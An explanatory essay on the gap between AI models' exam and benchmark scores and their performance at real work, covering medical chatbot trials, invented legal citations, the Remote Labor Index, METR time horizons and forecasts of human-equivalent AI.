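| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model's messages to the participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
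| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

About a quarter of the right answers were lost because the model never mentioned a relevant condition. An even larger share were lost because the model mentioned one but the participant left it out of the final answer. The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high in the group without a chatbot.

The models were less accurate at choosing a course of action, getting it right 56.3% of the time on average when working alone. Participants who used them chose correctly less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the group without a chatbot.

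The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the participant's first message left out information that was needed to identify the condition and that a doctor would have asked for. Only seven of those participants added more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The models' answers included an average of 2.2 possible conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct. Participants were barely better than chance at choosing among them.

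Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in their scenarios. The models usually scored above the 60% pass mark, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well people did when using the models. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions about a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users gave the right answer.

The lack of correlation is weaker evidence than the gap itself. Each scenario had about 24 questions, so a score of 80% has a standard error of about eight points, enough to hide a modest correlation. A less artificial test, in which a language model played the patient, also overestimated how well real people would do. The model named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than they did.

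Doctors using a model also tend to perform worse than the model does alone. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* lists three randomised studies that measured this.

| Task | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, six cases, GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Next steps for the patient, five cases, GPT-4 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Diagnosis, 302 published cases, PaLM 2 with extra training | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |

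Unlike the public, doctors did at least slightly better with AI than without it. In the second study, they did about as well as GPT-4 alone. Wei Xing, a mathematician at the University of Sheffield, told the Science Media Centre that doctors may have been deferring to the AI. In the first study, doctors with GPT-4 gained only two of a possible 18 points, which suggests that they deferred to it too little.

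### Why the medical studies disagree

Differences in marking explain most of the conflict between results on differential diagnosis. Brodeur and colleagues gave full credit to any list that included the right diagnosis, whatever else was on it. Rao and colleagues failed any answer that included a wrong item. A list of ten conditions that includes the right one could therefore get full marks in one study and zero in the other.

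The blogger allenlimd argues in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* that awarding points for each correct item listed favours models because they write long answers. On one question in a set of five management cases, candidates could earn 19 points from 22 items and lose none for ordering unnecessary tests. In another experiment, o1-preview proposed more than 30 tests for a patient who turned out to have Crohn's disease, and the markers still rated the plan "helpful".

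This is a good reason to distrust the gap between 89% and 34%, especially since the physicians' scores came from an earlier study with different markers. But answer length is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because GPT-4 can also write long answers and scored only 42% on the same cases.

The amount of information also affects performance, though perhaps not in the way Rao and colleagues suggest. The models they tested did worst at the start of a case, when little was known. In the Boston hospital, o1 also did worst at the start, but its lead over physicians was largest then because the physicians did even worse. A low early score therefore doesn't show that doctors would do better. MAI-DxO's results are also hard to reconcile with the idea that models need someone to collect the facts for them.

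The models' age only partly explains the results. GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ were not reasoning models, and the public used them in the autumn of 2024. A newer model might ask better questions, but Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether gains on medical tests would help real users. Rao and colleagues tested several models newer than o1 and reported less encouraging results, though they turned off the optional reasoning modes, which could have lowered some scores.

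The user's effect is the clearest of these causes. In the public trial, success at naming a condition fell from about 95% when the models worked alone to about a third when people used them, although the models and scenarios were the same. A hospital therefore has to test a chatbot with patients to find out whether it will help them.

Exam scores still have some use. GPT-4 did better than its predecessors on licensing questions, and reasoning models did better than GPT-4. On 70 of the New England Journal cases, o1-preview gave an exact or very close diagnosis 88.6% of the time, compared with 72.9% for GPT-4. Newer models also generally did better in Rao and colleagues' study.

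Safety seems to correlate less strongly with exam scores. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* describes a test of 31 models on 100 real requests from family doctors to specialists. Some models gave potentially severely harmful advice in up to 22.2% of cases, and safety scores correlated only moderately with scores on knowledge tests. Knowing more seems to help, but a hospital could not use MedQA scores to choose a safe model.

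### Why an exam can be valid for people and not for models

A licensing exam covers only a small part of a job, and this works reasonably well because the candidates are all people. They can remember what a client told them yesterday, notice when somebody is upset and ask a question when something doesn't make sense. They have usually also finished a long course during which teachers watched them work. Examiners can take all this for granted and test specialised knowledge and the ability to apply it, which vary most between candidates.

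Suppose a job requires both the knowledge on the exam and a set of abilities that the exam leaves out. The chance that someone who passes can do the job is

P(able to do the job) = P(has the knowledge) × P(has the other abilities, given the knowledge)

If 95% of human candidates who pass have the knowledge being tested, and 95% of those can do the job, then about 90% of those who pass can do the job. A model that passes may also have a 95% chance of having the knowledge. But the exam doesn't measure the chance that a model with the knowledge can do the job, and we can't assume the human figure applies, because models acquired their knowledge in a completely different way. If that chance were 40%, a model with the same exam score would have a 38% chance of being able to do the job.

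Davis complained in 2014 that exams omit what everyone knows, and the public trial is a good example. Medical schools teach students to interview patients and check that they can, so a written exam can supply the symptoms. The three chatbots had learned the medicine without that training, and they often failed to find out the symptoms of the people they were talking to.

Licensing authorities require more than written exams from people. New doctors work under supervision, and reactor operators have to pass an operating test. An employer who treats a model's exam score as a licence therefore gives that score more weight than a person's score would get.

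Passing an exam is not enough evidence that a model can do a job. The model may still have the abilities the exam doesn't measure, and researchers can test for them directly. MAI-DxO's results suggest that by 2026 models could choose useful questions and diagnostic tests, at least when a cooperative program was answering.

### Invented cases in court

Bar examiners never had to test whether candidates could tell real cases from ones they had invented. In March 2023, the month OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed the bar exam, lawyers for a man suing the airline Avianca cited several cases invented by ChatGPT in a filing to a New York federal court. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it said yes. In June, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca*.

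The bar exam could hardly have revealed that AI models make up court judgments, because its multiple-choice questions require no citations and its performance tests supply the cases and statutes. Examiners have no reason to check for fabricated judgments, since a graduate who knows enough law to pass is very unlikely to invent one, quote from it and file it in court.

At the time, ChatGPT was probably running GPT-3.5, which had failed the bar exam, so the case doesn't show that a model with a passing score would have done the same. But o3, which got top grades on some of Maryland's law finals, still gave many false references in its Japanese bar essays. A search tool can help a model find real cases. The lawyers could also have looked the cases up themselves, so they were partly at fault, as the users were in the medical trial.

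### Paid freelance projects

While the studies discussed so far cover parts of a job, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested whole pieces of paid work. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which also built Humanity's Last Exam, gave real freelance projects that human professionals had already completed to AI agents, which are models that can use software and take many steps by themselves. The index is the share of projects on which evaluators judge the agent's work to be at least as good as the professional's.

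When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Models had by then been above 90% on MMLU for almost two years and had just passed 90% on GPQA Diamond, so those scores were a poor measure of readiness for work.

The index then rose quickly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reports a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort on November 9, 2026.

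| Measure | Best score by October 2025 | Latest score |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 92.4% | 96.3% |
| Maryland law finals, average grade | 3.79 | 3.92 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 25.3% | 56.8% |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% | 41.3% |

The first two measures barely moved because they had little room left to rise. Humanity's Last Exam had more room and rose by 31 points, while the index rose by 39. Exams may stop tracking progress at professional work mostly when they saturate, though two series that both rise over one year are not much evidence for this.

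The recent scores also show that a saturated exam can reveal little about performance at work. Anthropic reports that GPT-6 Astra scored about 21% on the index, half of Fable 5.2's score. Yet GPT-6 Astra had the best listed score on GPQA Diamond, less than four points short of perfect.

This rise is the best evidence against treating the gap between exams and work as a reason to expect little from AI. In 2025, agents failed 97.5% of paid projects despite excellent exam results. About 13 months later, they failed 58.7%. The index rose by 3.3 in log-odds over that period, nearly as much as GPQA Diamond scores did in three years. The comparison is rough, partly because a score of 2.5% rests on very few successes, but the low score in 2025 was clearly not a sign of a lasting barrier. The length of software tasks that models can complete has also been growing fast.

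At a score of 41.3%, most projects still fell short of the professional's work. A client would have to check every result, and for some projects that could take much of the time the agent had saved. Remote freelance projects also poorly represent work in medicine or law, where a practitioner has to deal with people and is responsible for the outcome.

Microsoft and the Boston hospital where o1 read the emergency records are planning a more relevant test for medicine. They plan to let consenting patients talk to MAI-DxO alongside their normal treatment, then compare its recommendations with their doctors' decisions. The patients will have to describe their own symptoms, and the chatbots of 2024 gave many fewer right answers when people had to do this.

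## Forecasting human-equivalent performance from exam trends

Models matched the average student on the bar exam's multiple-choice questions within months of the first test, and they overtook PhD experts on GPQA Diamond within a year. It is tempting to extend such a rise to a date when AI will be able to do the work of a lawyer or a scientist. That inference depends on five claims:

1. Test scores rose at a known rate.
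2. They rose because models became more capable, and not because of leaked questions, better prompts or more generous counting.
3. Models will keep improving at about the same rate.
4. A model that matches a group of people on a test can also do their work.
5. Once a model can do the work, employers will soon use it for that.

Results on newly written exams and Epoch AI's repeat tests are good evidence that models really became more capable. But matching experts' exam scores does not by itself mean matching their ability at work. In September 2024, o1 outscored OpenAI's experts on GPQA Diamond, yet more than a year later GPT-5.2 still failed most of FrontierScience's research problems. Careful forecasters therefore use exams as one part of a longer argument, which also has to explain why scores rose.

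### Aschenbrenner's case for 2027

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known forecast of this kind in June 2024. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he called it "strikingly plausible" that models would be able to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027.

He likened GPT-2, from 2019, to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, partly because GPT-4 beat most high-school students on their own exams. He attributed the rise to growth in "effective compute", which he measured in orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Effective compute combines the computing power used to train a model with improvements in algorithms, which get the same result from less computing.

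| Orders of magnitude | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | Aschenbrenner's forecast for the next four years |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 3.5 to 4 | 2, perhaps 3 |
| Algorithms | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3, best guess 2 |
| Total | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6, best guess 5 |

He added "unhobbling", his word for removing handicaps such as having to answer at once, without tools or long-term memory. He couldn't put a number on it but thought it had mattered about as much as the extra computing power. He reasoned that if one jump of this size had taken models from the level of a preschooler to that of a high-school student, another would produce something like an expert colleague.

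His best guess of five orders of magnitude in four years is slightly generous. He estimated that computing power and algorithms were each improving by half an order of magnitude a year, which adds up to four orders of magnitude over that period, so reaching five would require something to grow faster than its trend.

The school ages are a bigger weakness. Nobody has a scale on which the distance from preschooler to high-school student equals the distance from high-school student to expert. GPT-4 could pass exams that no preschooler could, but it lacked abilities that every preschooler has. Davis had pointed out this kind of mismatch a decade earlier. Aschenbrenner admitted that the comparison was flawed. He also said that his error bars were large and that progress could stall if developers ran out of training text.

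The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* notes that he launched an investment fund for AGI alongside the essay, so he had a financial interest in the forecast. That is a reason to check his claims, though he also stood to lose money if he was wrong.

### How his nearer predictions fared

Aschenbrenner made several predictions that readers can already check. The table's figures for computer use and revenue come from Epoch AI.

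| Prediction in June 2024 | Result |
|---|---|
| Models will reach expert level on GPQA, about 80%, within "the next generation or two" | o3 scored 87.7% on GPQA Diamond in December 2024 |
| Models will learn to reason at length and correct their own errors | OpenAI released o1 in September 2024 |
| Models will use a computer as a person does | The best score on simple computer tasks rose from 24.5% to 72.6% during 2025 |
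| The economic value of models will grow tenfold every year or two | Leading AI companies' revenue grew about 4.8-fold in 2025, a pace of tenfold in 18 months |
| An AI "drop-in remote worker" will exist by the end of 2027 | Not yet due |

His record is very good, especially on reasoning. In mid-2024, when models mostly answered immediately, he correctly identified longer reasoning as the next large gain. Revenue growth is within his range, though revenue is only a rough proxy for economic value.

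Aschenbrenner's remote worker matters most for human-equivalent performance, and the evidence on it is mixed. The best agent's score on the Remote Labor Index had reached 41.3% by November 2026. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, including the two models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The remote worker would also have to join a company, learn its business and work alone for weeks.

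### Betting against the line

Aschenbrenner also argued that sceptics had repeatedly named things that deep learning, the method behind language models, could not do, only for models to do them soon afterwards. One of his examples was the MATH benchmark. Its makers wrote that it would be impractical to achieve strong mathematical reasoning just by making models larger, and that researchers would probably need new algorithms. The best score rose from about 5% to 50% in a year.

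*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* was partly right that existing methods would fall short, since Minerva owed much of its score to new ones. Its mistake, if any, was about how long the new methods would take. A sceptic can be right about the limits of today's methods and still underestimate how fast scores will rise.

Experts continue to get such forecasts wrong. The 2021 forecasters underestimated AI performance on both MATH and MMLU. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute spent five months building a simulated company network as its hardest hacking test and predicted that no model released that year would break in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

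These examples are good evidence against assuming that a hard test will stay hard, but weaker evidence for any particular date, because people remember the sceptics' wrong forecasts and rarely count the optimists' wrong ones. The paper "Humanity's Last Exam", for example, was too optimistic about scores in 2025.

### The forecasts for 2025

A fairer check counts every forecast in a set, whether it was too high or too low. Around the end of 2024, 421 people forecast the state of AI a year later in a survey by the AI Digest. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the actual outcomes.

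| Benchmark | Score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems, where 1 is an expert's result) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

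The median forecasts were almost exact on two benchmarks and far too low on Cybench. The misses on SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld were about equal in log-odds but in opposite directions, so the group had no strong overall bias. On Cybench, some respondents expected companies to withhold high scores because such scores would suggest dangerous hacking skills. Some RE-Bench forecasts exceeded 1.82, the estimated maximum for a perfect set of solutions, which suggests that these respondents extended a trend line without checking for a ceiling.

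Forecasts of AI's effects were worse. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The median was this low even though half of the respondents expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Respondents also overestimated public concern. The median respondent expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

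Respondents who expected human-equivalent AI by 2030 predicted the scores about as well as those who expected it later. We therefore can't use their accuracy in predicting benchmark scores to determine which group is right about when it will arrive. Two people can agree on every score for next year and still disagree by decades about when AI will replace workers, because they interpret the scores differently.

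### METR's time horizon

An exam score can't show much progress above 95%. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, avoids this problem by measuring the length of the tasks a model can complete. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), METR's chart has drawn more public attention than any other measure of AI progress.

METR pays skilled professionals to do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the tasks to a model and fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the time a task takes a person, the curve has roughly this form:

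log-odds of success = *β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)

The model succeeds half the time when *t* equals *h*, so *h* is its 50% time horizon. The slope *β* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A horizon of two hours means the model has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours, though the model itself usually finishes much faster.

In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) lists time horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, four minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 the best public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimated that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

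METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains why a long time horizon does not mean AI can do whole jobs. The people METR times have about five years' experience on average but, like new hires, start with no knowledge of the project. An employee who knows the project may do the same task much faster. The tasks are also self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and models do worse on messier tasks or when people judge the whole result.

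The time-horizon measure has no maximum, but METR's tasks limit how long a horizon it can measure reliably. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even its expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated, and by May METR was warning that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable. Claude Opus 4.6's estimated horizon of 12 hours had an interval of 5 to 66 hours because the model could already do some of the hardest tasks available. METR can fix this only by adding longer tasks, as it did in November.

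### From 27 hours to a month of work

A full-time month is about 167 hours (2,000 hours a year divided by 12). Reaching that from 27 hours takes log₂(167/27), or 2.6, doublings. That would take about nine months at 3.6 months per doubling, or about 18 months at the seven-month doubling time METR estimated in early 2025.

The estimated rate depends on which models and tasks are included. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, calculated separate rates for 2024 and the first part of 2025. When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January 2026, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days for the same models.

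| Estimate | Doubling time | Months from 27 to 167 hours | Date reached, from November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, early 2025 | 7 months | 18 | about June 2028 |
| Greenblatt, for 2024 | 185 days | 16 | March 2028 |
| Greenblatt, for 2025 up to August | 135 days | 12 | November 2027 |
| METR, since 2024, old tasks | 109 days | 9 | September 2027 |
| METR, since 2024, revised tasks | 89 days | 8 | July 2027 |
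| METR, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 9 | September 2027 |

The starting point is uncertain too. If the interval around 27 hours were proportionally as wide as the one for Claude Opus 4.6, it would run from 11 to 149 hours. At the fastest recent pace METR reported in November, the wait would then range from under a month to 14 months. The new tasks should make the interval narrower.

A 50% success rate is also a low standard for an employee. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Opus 4.5's horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and only 27 minutes at 80%. If the same ratio held for the best models of November 2026, their 80% horizon would be about 2.5 hours. Reaching 167 hours would take six doublings, or about 22 months at the faster rate and 42 at the slower one.

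So far, forecasters who expected the pace to slow have done no better than those who expected a leap. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January 2026 revision, predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, but growth had not slowed by November 2026. Greenblatt saw reasonable arguments for an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but GPT-5, the leading model that month, reached a little over two hours.

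### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Every date in the table assumes a constant doubling time. The forecasts with the soonest dates instead assume that it will shrink because models help build their successors. This is now the best argument for expecting human-equivalent AI soon, since some evidence for it comes from inside a leading company.

Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times, and reports that METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI use. METR saw no sign of a major obstacle in the next 12 months but had little confidence in that finding.

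The result surprised informed people. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, now expects AI to start rapidly improving itself in 2027. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

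If each doubling takes less time than the last, the forecast depends almost entirely on the percentage by which the time shrinks, which nobody has measured. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each one after that takes 20% less time than the one before. An unlimited number of doublings would then fit into 3.6/(1 − 0.8), or 18 months. If each took 10% less time, they would fit into 36 months, and if the time stayed constant, no finite period would be long enough. No real process doubles without limit, so the assumption has to fail at some point.

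The evidence for the speed-up is also hard to check, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. METR warned that the underlying index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the improvement. It also warned that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that higher spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration. Cotra herself says the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

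### Why the line may mislead

The data series are short. Krakauer's fitted curves, for example, rested on too few record scores to show where a trend will bend. But a trend estimated from a short series can still hold up. METR's first hint that time horizons had begun doubling every three to five months came from only six data points, and its later estimate of 3.6 months is within that range.

The choice of tests is a more serious problem. Researchers prefer tasks with answers that a computer can check, because these tasks are cheap to mark. Developers can also train models on them by trial and error, rewarding each right answer, which makes them easier for models to learn. A trend across such tasks will therefore probably overstate progress on other tasks.

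METR's November tests included some tasks without checkable answers. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score, but given these results, a date calculated from software tasks can't simply be applied to work that depends on judgement.

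When scores level off near an exam's ceiling, forecasters may expect too little further progress. They may also read too much into a near-perfect score by overlooking abilities that the exam does not measure. More data from the same exam would not correct either error.

### What happens on real research tasks

The widest gap between performance on tests and at work is inside the AI companies themselves. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), calculated that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google. The task lengths extrapolated from the models' benchmark scores were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

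A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings. If horizons on real work doubled every 3.6 months, they would reach the benchmarks' present level in a year and a half, though the benchmark horizons would also have grown by then. Naam's stronger argument is that horizons are growing more slowly on real work than on the benchmarks, so the gap is widening.

The underlying data partly support this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) gives the estimated share of its research tasks that agents completed by themselves.

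| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These shares allow a rough comparison with METR's horizons. If typical tasks in the two groups take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, a METR-style curve fitted to each month's two results gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. That is a doubling time of five months, longer than METR's 3.6 months but shorter than its old estimate of seven. At that rate, agents would need 31 months to go from 2.2 hours to 167 hours, reaching it around May 2029.

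At 80% success, the same curves give task lengths of about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, which is hardly any progress. These estimates are extrapolated far below the shortest tasks in the table, but they fit Naam's finding of slow growth. Agents seem to have become much more likely to complete long tasks but only slightly more reliable on short ones. The estimates may also miss some progress, because researchers probably give better agents harder work.

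Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Models will therefore probably reach human level on different parts of an AI researcher's work at very different times.

### Ability and adoption

Even if models reach human-equivalent performance on most office tasks, they would not necessarily transform the economy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish progress in AI methods from the slower work of building useful products and the still slower process of adopting them. Factories, for example, gained little from electric motors until their owners reorganised production around them, which took decades.

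They do not depend on AI progress being slow. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but do not assume that this will lead to superintelligence. They expect the pace of AI's effects to depend on how quickly people and organisations change, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

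Aschenbrenner anticipated part of this argument. He agreed that companies would need to do a lot of work to fit limited models into their operations, but argued that a true drop-in worker would require hardly any, because a company could treat it like a new employee. Businesses might therefore barely use the intermediate models and then adopt the drop-in worker very quickly.

The disagreement is largely about whether such a worker will be reliable at all its tasks when it first arrives. If models become excellent at some tasks while remaining unreliable at others, as in OpenAI's data, companies will have to reorganise around the models' weaknesses, and Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with electricity is a good guide. If the weaknesses disappear within a year or two, Aschenbrenner's reply becomes much stronger. The revenue figures for 2025 are some evidence against slow adoption, though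 companies can spend heavily on AI long before it replaces any workers. In medicine and law, rules about who may practise would slow adoption in either case.

### Making a forecast testable

A forecast such as "human-level AI by 2027" is hard to test because people can argue afterwards about what it meant. The survey for 2025 defined the machines it asked about as better than human workers at "every task", which nobody could check in full. Even a precise question can become impossible to answer. The same survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, and OpenAI then removed the category.

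A testable forecast specifies the task, the people the AI is compared with, the date and the degree of uncertainty. For example, a forecaster could give a 60% chance that by December 31, 2027, a public model working alone will complete at least half of 50 unpublished software projects that each take programmers with five years' experience about 167 hours. Reviewers who do not know which work is the model's would have to rate it at least as good as the programmers'.

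Stating a percentage makes it possible to score the forecaster. A common score is the squared difference between the stated chance and the outcome, where 1 means the event happened and 0 means it did not. Lower scores are better. A 60% forecast scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't, while a 95% forecast scores 0.0025 or 0.90. A forecaster who gives a range of dates should also state how likely the true date is to fall inside it.

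The human comparison would take 8,350 hours, or more than four years of full-time work, even with only one programmer attempting each of the 50 projects. The result would still be imprecise, since a score of 50% on 50 projects has a standard error of seven percentage points. Forecasters can learn something sooner from METR's existing time-horizon measure. The best public models should reach horizons of about 270 hours by November 2027 if horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, or about 90 hours if they double every seven months.
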